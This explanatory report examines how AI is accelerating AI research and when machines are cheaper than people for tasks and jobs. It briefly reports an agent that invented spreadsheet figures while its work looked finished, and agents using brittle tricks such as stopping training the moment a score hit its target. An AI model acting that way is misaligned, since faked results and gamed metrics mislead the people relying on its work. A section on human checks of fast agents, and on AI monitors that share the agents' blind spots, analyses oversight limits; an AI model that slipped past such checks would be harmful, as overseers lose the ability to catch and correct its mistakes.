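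Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a larger figure, reporting that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote a note on this figure, and one of its readers made an argument that amounts to Amdahl's law. If half of the engineers' time went on other work, and code was useless without that work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code worth writing. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI also sped up the other work or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

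Software jobs that are nearly all coding can go extremely fast. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted the old version's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. The new version had to do what the old one did, so nobody had to decide what it should do, and developers could compare the two by running them side by side.

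The engineer cannot have read all the resulting code carefully. At 500 lines an hour, which is quick for a careful review, a program of that length would take more than 1,000 hours to read, and 11 days contain only 264. The port was fast partly because automatic tests could do checking that would have taken a person months.

### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

A company with a fixed budget for chips can often choose between running one copy of a model quickly and running many copies slowly. If both options did the same amount of thinking in total, the fast copy would finish a hundred separate problems about as soon as a hundred slow copies would. It would also be faster on a single problem where each step depends on the one before, because the slow copies couldn't work on the steps at the same time. In practice, speed costs extra, so the slow copies usually do more thinking for the money.

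Searching for something that is easy to recognise divides very well. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a chance q of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success (q = 0.001), the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 99.995%. The formula fails if the attempts are not independent. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and if none of them would ever think of the right approach, running 10,000 is no better than running one. A search also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded, which is much harder for business plans than for proofs.

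Other work requires each copy to keep track of what the others are doing. Ten workers can form 45 pairs, while 10,000 can form nearly 50 million. If each of 10,000 agents wrote a hundred-word note every hour and read everyone else's, each would have to read about a million words an hour. Organisations deal with this by having managers summarise, but summaries leave out details, sometimes ones that other people need. Copies of a model have some advantages over people, since they can all start from the same briefing and never take leave, but reading still takes time and uses tokens.

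OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the best-known success from using large numbers of agents. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years without a break. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, so one person wouldn't necessarily have needed a century. The result suggests that the agents could divide much of the search among themselves. But nobody has published a run with a tenth as many agents, which might have taken ten times as long or hardly any longer.

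Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the final proof. The starting point of the 88 hours is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours do not include some of the thinking that led to the proof.

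### A slowed-down AI company

No company yet has a workforce of machines that match its best researchers at many times human speed, so estimates of what one would achieve rely on analogy. In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, proposed estimating the effect of faster researchers by first imagining slower ones. Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher and Eli Lifland a forecaster. They describe three companies with the same total amount of computing:

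| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | None better than today's median | Like a leading AI company's | All among the world's best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research. It has 200,000 copies of the AI, each doing 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working day and night accounts for about a factor of three of this 50-fold speedup.

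Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match it in at most a tenth of a year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so anyone who accepts this guess should expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who doubts this has to explain why slowing researchers down would affect progress much more than speeding them up.

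Greenblatt and Lifland assume that coordination problems cancel much of the benefit of adding staff. In their comparison, going from SlowCorp's 800 researchers to NormalCorp's 4,000, a fivefold increase, multiplies effective labour by 5^0.7, or about 3.1. Going from 4,000 to AutomatedCorp's 200,000, a fiftyfold increase, multiplies it by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. The last 196,000 researchers therefore increase labour by about the same proportion as the 3,200 before them. Nearly all the rest of AutomatedCorp's advantage must come from speed and quality.

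There are good reasons why the two steps might differ. People who have only a week waste much of it getting started, but those with a year would not, so SlowCorp may be worse off than its lack of time alone suggests. Greenblatt and Lifland also consider a farmer who grows wheat with land and water. With a hundredth of the water, the farmer would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water would add little without more land. They doubt that AI research works like this, because the computing power used for research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, and adding more still seems to help.

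Readers of *Slow corporations* on the forum LessWrong disputed this last point. One argued that experiments close to the size of the largest models are the scarce resource, and that companies can't run many more of these than they used to, because the largest models have grown along with the supply of chips. Many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Researchers could hardly have learned how to train models to reason or use tools by studying tiny models, which were too weak to do either. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could choose to build smaller models, so that many of its experiments would be near full size. It might give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, but a company moving 20 times as fast could soon recover that.

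Another reader calculated that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, and argued that it wouldn't know how to use them because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had so few people would have automated its experiments long ago. This weakens the intuition behind the whole argument, because SlowCorp would fail partly from the shock of a sudden change. But AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, and nobody knows how well its methods would suit an enormous supply of fast researchers.

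Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a similar scenario. They thought overall progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, a wide range that reflects how little anyone knows. Some expected abundant AI labour to get much more out of the same chips by catching subtle bugs, stopping hopeless experiments early and designing better ones. Others thought this would make little difference.

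### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled on well-specified tasks, which is the best measurement so far of AI speeding up AI research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, along with survey responses and data on computing and staff numbers. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

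A doubling sounds modest beside an eightfold rise in code, but it may require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. She took no part in her METR colleagues' study. Her argument has four steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in computing stays the same, the methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
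2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing. With the computing fixed, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, so the range becomes 4 to 9.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses these up sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labour.
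4. The present speed-up of labour may therefore be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, with everything from reading to meetings going ten times as fast. Cotra stresses that this differs from giving every researcher nine assistants. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to define serial labour acceleration. Hiring could probably never have produced such a gain, because larger teams are harder to coordinate.

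Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share that METR credits to AI. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI multiplies a company's research labour by five, progress becomes about 2.4 times as fast with the same computing, and five times as fast with five times the computing. A company whose researchers have sped up therefore has a strong reason to buy them more chips. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. The company may have the extra chips because of AI, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. But if Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage or a law limiting chips would slow the research down.

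The same formula gives a rough check on the slow-company argument. AutomatedCorp's 50-fold speed and larger staff amount to about 160 times as much labour, which the formula converts to a factor of about 16 (160^0.55). Better researchers could bring the total close to Greenblatt's guess of 20. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no ceiling, because it assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. The critics who point to near-full-size experiments deny that assumption. A doubling is too small to show who is right, since a formula with a ceiling of three would fit it equally well.

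Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where a machine can check its own work, so progress on messier work could be slower.

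### People as a slow step

Human approval of an agent's work is a slow step too. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person then spends 10 minutes checking it. Skipping the check would save a sixth of the total time. If the agent becomes 14 times as fast, its part takes under four minutes, and skipping the check would save almost three quarters of the total. People would be much more tempted to skip it, even though it catches as many mistakes as before.

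When OpenAI uses Ultrafast to deal with failures in its own systems, the model reads the logs, suggests a cause and helps to prepare a repair, and engineers decide whether to use the repair. They can't follow everything the model does before they decide. Keeping up with one copy at 750 tokens a second would take about 135 people, each reading 250 words a minute.

The damage from a mistake depends on how much happens before somebody stops it:

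actions before the stop = response time × actions per minute × number of copies

If a person needs half an hour to notice a fault, one agent that takes two wrong actions a minute will have taken 60 by then, and a hundred copies running at 14 times the speed will have taken 84,000. Something similar happened before language models existed. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

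Other models can monitor some of the agents' work, since they read as fast as the agents write. They help most when they fail in different ways from the agents, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same model. Raising an alarm also does little good if nobody has the time or authority to act on it.

Outside reviewers also struggle to keep up when AI progress speeds up. METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic, and at double the old pace the company's models improved as much in that time as they used to in 22 weeks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress of twice the earlier rate, and Cotra judged from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

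American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, so that people can find out what is happening. Companies could similarly let agents work at full speed on anything that someone can undo, but make them wait for a person's approval before they send money or delete the only copy of a file. These waits add little time if such actions are rare. If they make up most of the job, the company has to give up either most of the speed or the chance to correct mistakes before they become permanent.

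## When a machine is cheaper than a person for a task

A machine is cheaper than a person for a task when the cost ratio, which is the machine's cost to complete the task divided by the person's, is below one. Both costs include failed attempts, the time someone spends checking the work, and any mistakes that get through. Most disagreements about the ratio come from leaving out one of these costs. Because of them, a machine can be much faster than a person and still cost more.

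### The cost of a success

Suppose each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R. If the attempts are independent and the buyer keeps trying until one succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/R. On average, therefore,

cost of a success = C / R

This formula comes from a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues, which METR describes in a review of ways to measure agents. By this measure, an agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten is no cheaper than one that costs $10 per attempt and always succeeds.

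In Wang and colleagues' study, a task cost an average of $24.79 when done by a freelancer and $2.39 when done by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent is cheaper per successful task if 2.39/R is less than 24.79, which means a success rate (R) above 9.6%. At a success rate of 10%, each success would cost $23.90, slightly less than the freelancer.

That result depends on somebody recognising a success for nothing. A program with good tests comes close to this, but somebody usually has to read a report to find out whether it is any good. If each check costs K, the buyer pays for one after every attempt:

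cost of a success = (C + K) / R

If each check costs $5, the agent needs to succeed about 30% of the time. Checking now costs twice as much as the attempt, which limits how much a cheaper model would help. Even if attempts were free, the agent would have to succeed more than 20% of the time.

Retrying works badly when a model fails the same task every time, as GPT-5 did with about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. A safer plan is to let the agent try once and give the failures to a person. If a person charges H, the average cost is

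C + K + (1 − R)H

This is less than H whenever R is above (C + K)/H, which is the same 30% as before, but the saving is smaller. At a 50% success rate, a finished task costs $19.79 on average, compared with $14.78 if independent retries work. According to METR, GDPval uses a calculation of this kind, which includes the cost of the model, an expert's review and having a person redo failed tasks.

The company also has to pay to set the machine up. If it spends $10,000 connecting an agent to its records and testing it, and the agent then saves $10 on each task, the company gets its money back after a thousand tasks. A company that processes invoices all year will easily reach that number, but one that only needs a single logo won't.

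People also fail, so a fair comparison applies the same formula to them. If a buyer has to pay again for one freelance job in ten, a successful job costs $27.54 on average instead of $24.79.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

So far, every check has caught every failure. The agent that invented figures for a spreadsheet in Wang and colleagues' study is a warning against assuming this, because its work looked finished. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, compare ways of doing a task by their expected net value:

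net value = sV − c

Here s is the chance of a good result, V is what a good result is worth, and c is the cost. A more expensive and more reliable method is worth paying for when V is greater than

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

where c₂ and s₂ belong to the more expensive method. The next table uses the two prices from Wang and colleagues, but the other numbers are invented.

| Method | Chance of a good result | Cost |
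|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90% | $2.39 |
| Machine with a person's feedback | 95% | $10.00 |
| Person alone | 98% | $24.79 |

The machine alone is the best choice for tasks worth up to about $152. Between $152 and $493, the feedback is worth paying for, and above $493 hiring the person is best. Yi and colleagues found the same order in a simulation using their observed costs and success rates, but they warn that the thresholds will move as models improve.

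When a bad result does damage, V has to include the damage. Suppose a correct tax form is worth $50 to a client, and an unnoticed mistake leads to a $1,000 penalty. V is then $1,050 per form. On average, using the machine alone leaves the client $57 worse off per form, while using the person, who costs ten times as much, leaves the client $4 better off.

This order holds only while the person is the most reliable option. A chess program gives better advice than a grandmaster and costs almost nothing, so there is no reason to hire a grandmaster to find the best move, even when a lot depends on it. If models become more reliable than people at filling in tax forms, high stakes will be a reason to use the model.

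UpBench shows how far the agents of 2025 were from that point. Yi and colleagues took 322 simple, fixed-price jobs from Upwork, the freelance marketplace they work for, and asked experienced freelancers to write 5 to 20 criteria for each. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of three models, met every essential criterion on 39.8% of the jobs. When it tried again with a freelancer's comments on its failures, the figure rose to 51.2%. The researchers didn't test a second attempt without comments, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt alone. Upwork benefits if buyers believe that AI needs freelancers, though the rise is not surprising.

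### Set-up costs and partial automation

Before language models could do much paid work, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied in *Beyond AI Exposure* when American firms would save money by using computer vision, which is software that interprets images, instead of people for visual tasks. Rai (2024) reports in *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs* that firms would save money on tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks, because the systems had large upfront costs.

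"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery where checking ingredients by eye takes up 6% of the bakers' work. With five bakers each earning $48,000 a year, the bakery spends $14,400 a year on these checks, which is less than cameras and a specially trained system would cost. A chain of a thousand such bakeries would spend $14.4 million a year on the same checks and could use one system for all of them.

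The 23% is a share of pay. Only 3% of the tasks were worth automating, though the researchers thought this could reach 40% by 2030 if data became cheaper and the systems more accurate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, predicts that firms will quickly automate the tasks where doing so is already profitable, and that progress will then slow because the remaining tasks will need much cheaper AI or new ways of selling it.

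The 2024 study treated automation as a choice between all and nothing. Its successor drops this assumption. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let a firm choose how accurate a system to pay for and leave the rest of the work to people. Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises, because each further improvement takes more data, more training and a larger model than the one before. An invented example shows what follows. A firm pays $100,000 a year for people to sort photographs, and can buy systems that handle different shares of the work:

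| Share the system handles | System | Remaining wages | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 100 firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,100 |
| 95% | $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $5,400 |
| 99% | $200,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 | $3,000 |

A firm on its own should buy the 80% system and keep some of its staff, because the best system would double its costs. But if a hundred firms share the price of the best system, it becomes the cheapest choice for all of them, and nearly all the human work disappears.

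Li and colleagues estimated the real costs for 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. For firms acting separately, the work worth automating accounted for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when one service could supply the whole economy. The two studies use different methods, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive.

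A language model is already a shared service, since its developer spreads the cost of training over very many users. A firm using one still has to connect it to its systems and find out where it fails, but rarely has to train anything. We can therefore infer little from the 2024 figure about what firms can profitably do with language models. The argument for partial automation still applies, because raising an agent's reliability from 95% to 99.9% can cost far more than reaching 95%.

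### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Time horizons have grown very quickly, but a longer horizon has little commercial use if the model needs so much computing that a person would be cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If it costs $20 to run a model on a task that takes a person two hours, the model's hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

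Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grows with its budget per task. At first the horizon grows faster than the budget, but eventually more money makes almost no difference. At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5's rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time.

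Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord compared the record horizons to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical, and expected real use to fall further and further behind the records. Ord said the evidence was only moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the prices of an older, very expensive one.

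A reply published in 2026 uses METR's data on individual tasks to reach the opposite conclusion. For each model, the author took the tasks it had solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon, and divided the cost of the model's tokens by the cost of a person doing the same task. For recent models, the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Horizons grew almost as fast, doubling about every three months, when the author counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of what a person would cost.

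The two methods give different results because Ord's uses the spending limit for each task and the reply's uses what the model actually spent. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it solved, but its time horizon reached that range only when the limit was above $10 a task. METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, so solving some four-hour tasks raises a model's horizon, even if the horizon stays well below four hours. Those long tasks need the high limit. In effect, Ord divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The reply estimates that this overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

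But the reply's method makes models look cheaper than they are, because it counts only successful attempts. Suppose a person would charge $100 for each of ten tasks, and a model solves five of them for $3 each but spends $20 failing at each of the others. Each successful attempt costs 3% of the human price, but the buyer pays $115 for five finished tasks, which is 23% of what a person would charge for them. The model also probably solves the easier tasks of a given length. When the author included failed attempts, the ratio of model cost to human cost rose for OpenAI's early reasoning models but hardly changed for most others, and there was still no upward trend. Selection is therefore a good reason to distrust the 3% figure, but a weaker reason to think that costs are rising.

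Neither method counts the cost of checking the model's work. A person on $120 an hour charges $1,200 for a ten-hour task, and a model's attempt at 3% of that price costs $36. If an engineer on the same rate spends an hour checking each attempt and half of them fail, each success costs $312, or 26% of the human price, and $240 of that pays for checking. For tasks that a model can do fairly often, the reply provides better evidence that computing is affordable. Ord's figures are more relevant to a buyer who wants tasks a model can only just manage, since those need the large budgets.

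### The latest time horizons

Estimates of the human cost also become less certain as tasks get longer. Paying experts to spend a week on each of many tasks is expensive, and as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If a task estimated to take a person forty hours really takes twenty, the ratio of machine cost to human cost is twice what it seems.

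Even so, horizons have grown faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November, the longest horizon was about a working week, and at the doubling rate Faisal reports, it would grow tenfold in a year.

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range longer tasks were steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes part of the early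 growth in horizons less impressive than it looked on the chart, but it doesn't affect the recent growth, which is all on tasks of many hours.

METR's November update also included tasks that a computer can't mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. When a model never succeeds at a task, its cost per success is infinite, even if its tokens are cheap.

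### The budget at which people overtake agents

Some work can't be graded as pass or fail. An engineer can nearly always make a program a little faster, for example, so the buyer wants to know how much improvement each dollar brings. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring such work by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

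METR estimated the cost of human labour in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors and had a model estimate the work behind every record. It estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate is probably too low, because contributors also used ideas from other people's research.

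METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments, and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The results for the two best depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Assumed cost when people make training 1% faster | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
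|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These two models made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, which is what one or two human contributions typically achieve. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas and called one of GPT-5.5's "the coolest". Other ideas were brittle tricks, such as stopping training the first time the score reached the target. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

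An agent that beats a person with $2,000 won't do twice as well if it is run twice. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, which in this case were mostly small adjustments to settings, so a second agent with the same reach finds none left. People work more slowly but can reach apples that the agents can't.

A sensible buyer switches from the agent to a person before spending reaches the expenditure horizon. The saving is greatest at the point where the next dollar would bring as much improvement from a person as from the agent. By the horizon the buyer has saved nothing, because a person would have achieved the same for the same money.

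The agents' experiments were wasteful and made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would change the horizons much, because the agents had mostly run out of good ideas. But it tested only agents working alone, and a person who uses an agent for the small adjustments and thinks about the larger changes might do better than either a person or an agent alone. The measure will also stop working if agents overtake people at every budget, because there will be no point at which people catch up.

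### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two well-known tests compare AI with professionals on paid work, and they give very different impressions. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experts judge whether a model's work or a professional's is better, without knowing which is which. When the test appeared, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

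For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 complete freelance projects, including video games, building designs, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This result is from October 2025, so the fair comparison is with GDPval's 47.6% rather than its later scores.

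Most of the gap comes from the kinds of work tested. GDPval tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a model can produce largely by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects depend on how something looks or sounds, and models are much weaker there. The projects are also longer, and a client can't use an animation that is only half finished. Mazeika and colleagues note that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. A high score on it shows that AI can help with many jobs, but not that it can deliver whole projects.

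By the earlier formula, an agent with a 2.5% chance of success is worth trying on a $200 project only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $5. That is too little to pay for a proper inspection of a set of architectural drawings. With a 47.6% chance, the buyer could spend up to $95 on both.

The comparison also depends on the person's pay. The freelancers on these projects earned about $22 an hour on average, far less than Ord's engineer. A machine that costs 3% as much as someone on $120 an hour costs about 16% as much as someone on $22 who takes the same time. The same agent can therefore save a lot of money in one country or profession but barely enough to justify using it in another.

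### What companies spend

Some companies now spend more on AI than on the people who use it. *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’* (Rogelberg, 2026) takes its title from a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, about his own team. Rogelberg treats the remark as evidence that AI is still more expensive than human labour, but it is weak evidence. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so much of its computing probably goes on training and testing models, which extra staff could not do by hand. Similarly, an observatory may spend more on its telescope than on its astronomers, but hiring more astronomers would not replace the telescope.

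Rogelberg also reports that Uber's chief technology officer had to rethink the company's budget in April 2026 because its use of AI coding tools had cost far more than planned. The total bill can grow even as each task gets cheaper, if people use the tools much more. Judging whether Uber wasted the money would require knowing what its engineers produced with it. Rogelberg supports the article's argument with the MIT team's 23%, describing it as a share of roles, but the figure is a share of pay for visual tasks and mostly reflects set-up costs.

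Today's prices may not last, which is a better reason for caution. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, says flat subscriptions don't cover what heavy users cost the provider. Fees for AI software rose by 20% to 37% in a year. A company that replaces staff because a subscription is cheap could have to pay much more later.

The price of a given level of ability has nevertheless been falling quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters to fall more slowly, by more than 90% over four years. Gartner's figure is for a model of the same size, while Epoch AI's also includes the gain from smaller models becoming able to do what only large ones could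 do before.

The imaginary bookkeeper from earlier costs $250 a day, while a machine needs $600 of computing. If prices fall at Epoch AI's slowest rate, the machine becomes cheaper in about five months. At Gartner's rate, it takes about a year and a half. Either way, a task that AI can do but is too expensive to give it may soon become affordable. The newest abilities are different, because the best available performance keeps getting more expensive even as any given level gets cheaper, according to a 2026 paper by Gundlach and colleagues quoted in METR's review.

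Falling token prices also don't reduce the cost of a person's time. In the $24.79 example, using a model at a tenth of the price would lower the required success rate from 30% to about 21%. Better automatic tests, or a model reliable enough to need fewer checks, would help more.

### Physical work

Most public figures for physical work are prices of machines, and very few are costs of finished tasks. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X offered its humanoid home robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. If it worked 160 hours a month, the rent would come to about $3 an hour, less than the minimum wage in any rich country. But 1X planned to have employees guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, and their time also costs money. A robot that takes three times as long as a person also costs three times as much per task as one that works at the person's speed.

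How often the buyer uses the robot matters even more. Over three years, a $20,000 robot costs $3.33 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year. If it folds laundry for two hours a week, it costs about $64 an hour, and most people could hire somebody for less. A language model doesn't have this problem, because a provider can give the same chips to another customer a moment later.

Failures are also more expensive in physical work. Google DeepMind's robot succeeded with 96% of its car parts in the trial at Mercedes-Benz. On a line that handles a thousand parts in a shift, that rate would mean 40 failures. If a worker needs five minutes to deal with each, the failures take up more than three hours of the shift, not counting any time the line is stopped. The formula for the cost of a success also assumes that a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. That assumption holds for an agent that can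 restore a spoiled file from a saved copy, but not for a robot that drops a plate and breaks it.

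## From single tasks to whole jobs

Once a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, an employer has a reason to stop paying people to do it. But employers hire people for jobs, and most jobs combine many tasks. Economists call a task exposed to AI if, for example, a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A widely cited 2023 paper estimated that about 19% of American workers had jobs in which at least half the tasks were exposed. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, says that people routinely misread such figures as forecasts of job losses. A worker who does half of their tasks twice as fast may become more valuable to the employer, or the employer may need fewer such workers.

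### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), apply this model to a single job. They assume that the qualities of a job's n tasks multiply:

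output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If any task has zero quality, the output is worthless. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality.

Suppose a lawyer spends four hours reviewing documents and four hours on strategy. Call the quality of each 1, so the output is 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then takes over the review at a quality of 0.8, and the lawyer spends all eight hours on strategy, which raises its quality to 2. The output is now 1.6, even though the machine reviews documents worse than the lawyer did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If machines take over k of the n tasks, output rises when

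θᵏ × (n / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1

Here θ is the machine's quality divided by the quality the person used to achieve. With nine of ten tasks automated, the machine needs to be only about 77% as good as the person was.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains how the focus mechanism could make this claim true and how the claim could turn out false. The weakest assumption in the model is that quality grows in proportion to time, since spending twice as long on strategy seldom makes it twice as good. If the lawyer's extra four hours improved the strategy by only 10%, the output would be 0.88, lower than before. The lawyer would do better to take on a second client, and the firm would need fewer lawyers unless it found more clients.

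The number of workers a firm needs therefore depends on customer demand as well as on how much machines raise each worker's output. In an example from Imas's essay, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. The firm then needs only one worker if customers want the same number of calculators as before, but twenty if the lower price leads them to buy twenty times as many.

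The effect of automation on an occupation also depends on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert part of an occupation. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with the difficult cases. Fewer people can do that job, so its pay can rise while employment falls. Satellite navigation, by contrast, meant that taxi drivers no longer had to memorise a city's streets, so more people could do the job. In such cases, employment can grow while pay falls. Someone who looks only at wages or only at employment could therefore misjudge what AI has done to an occupation.

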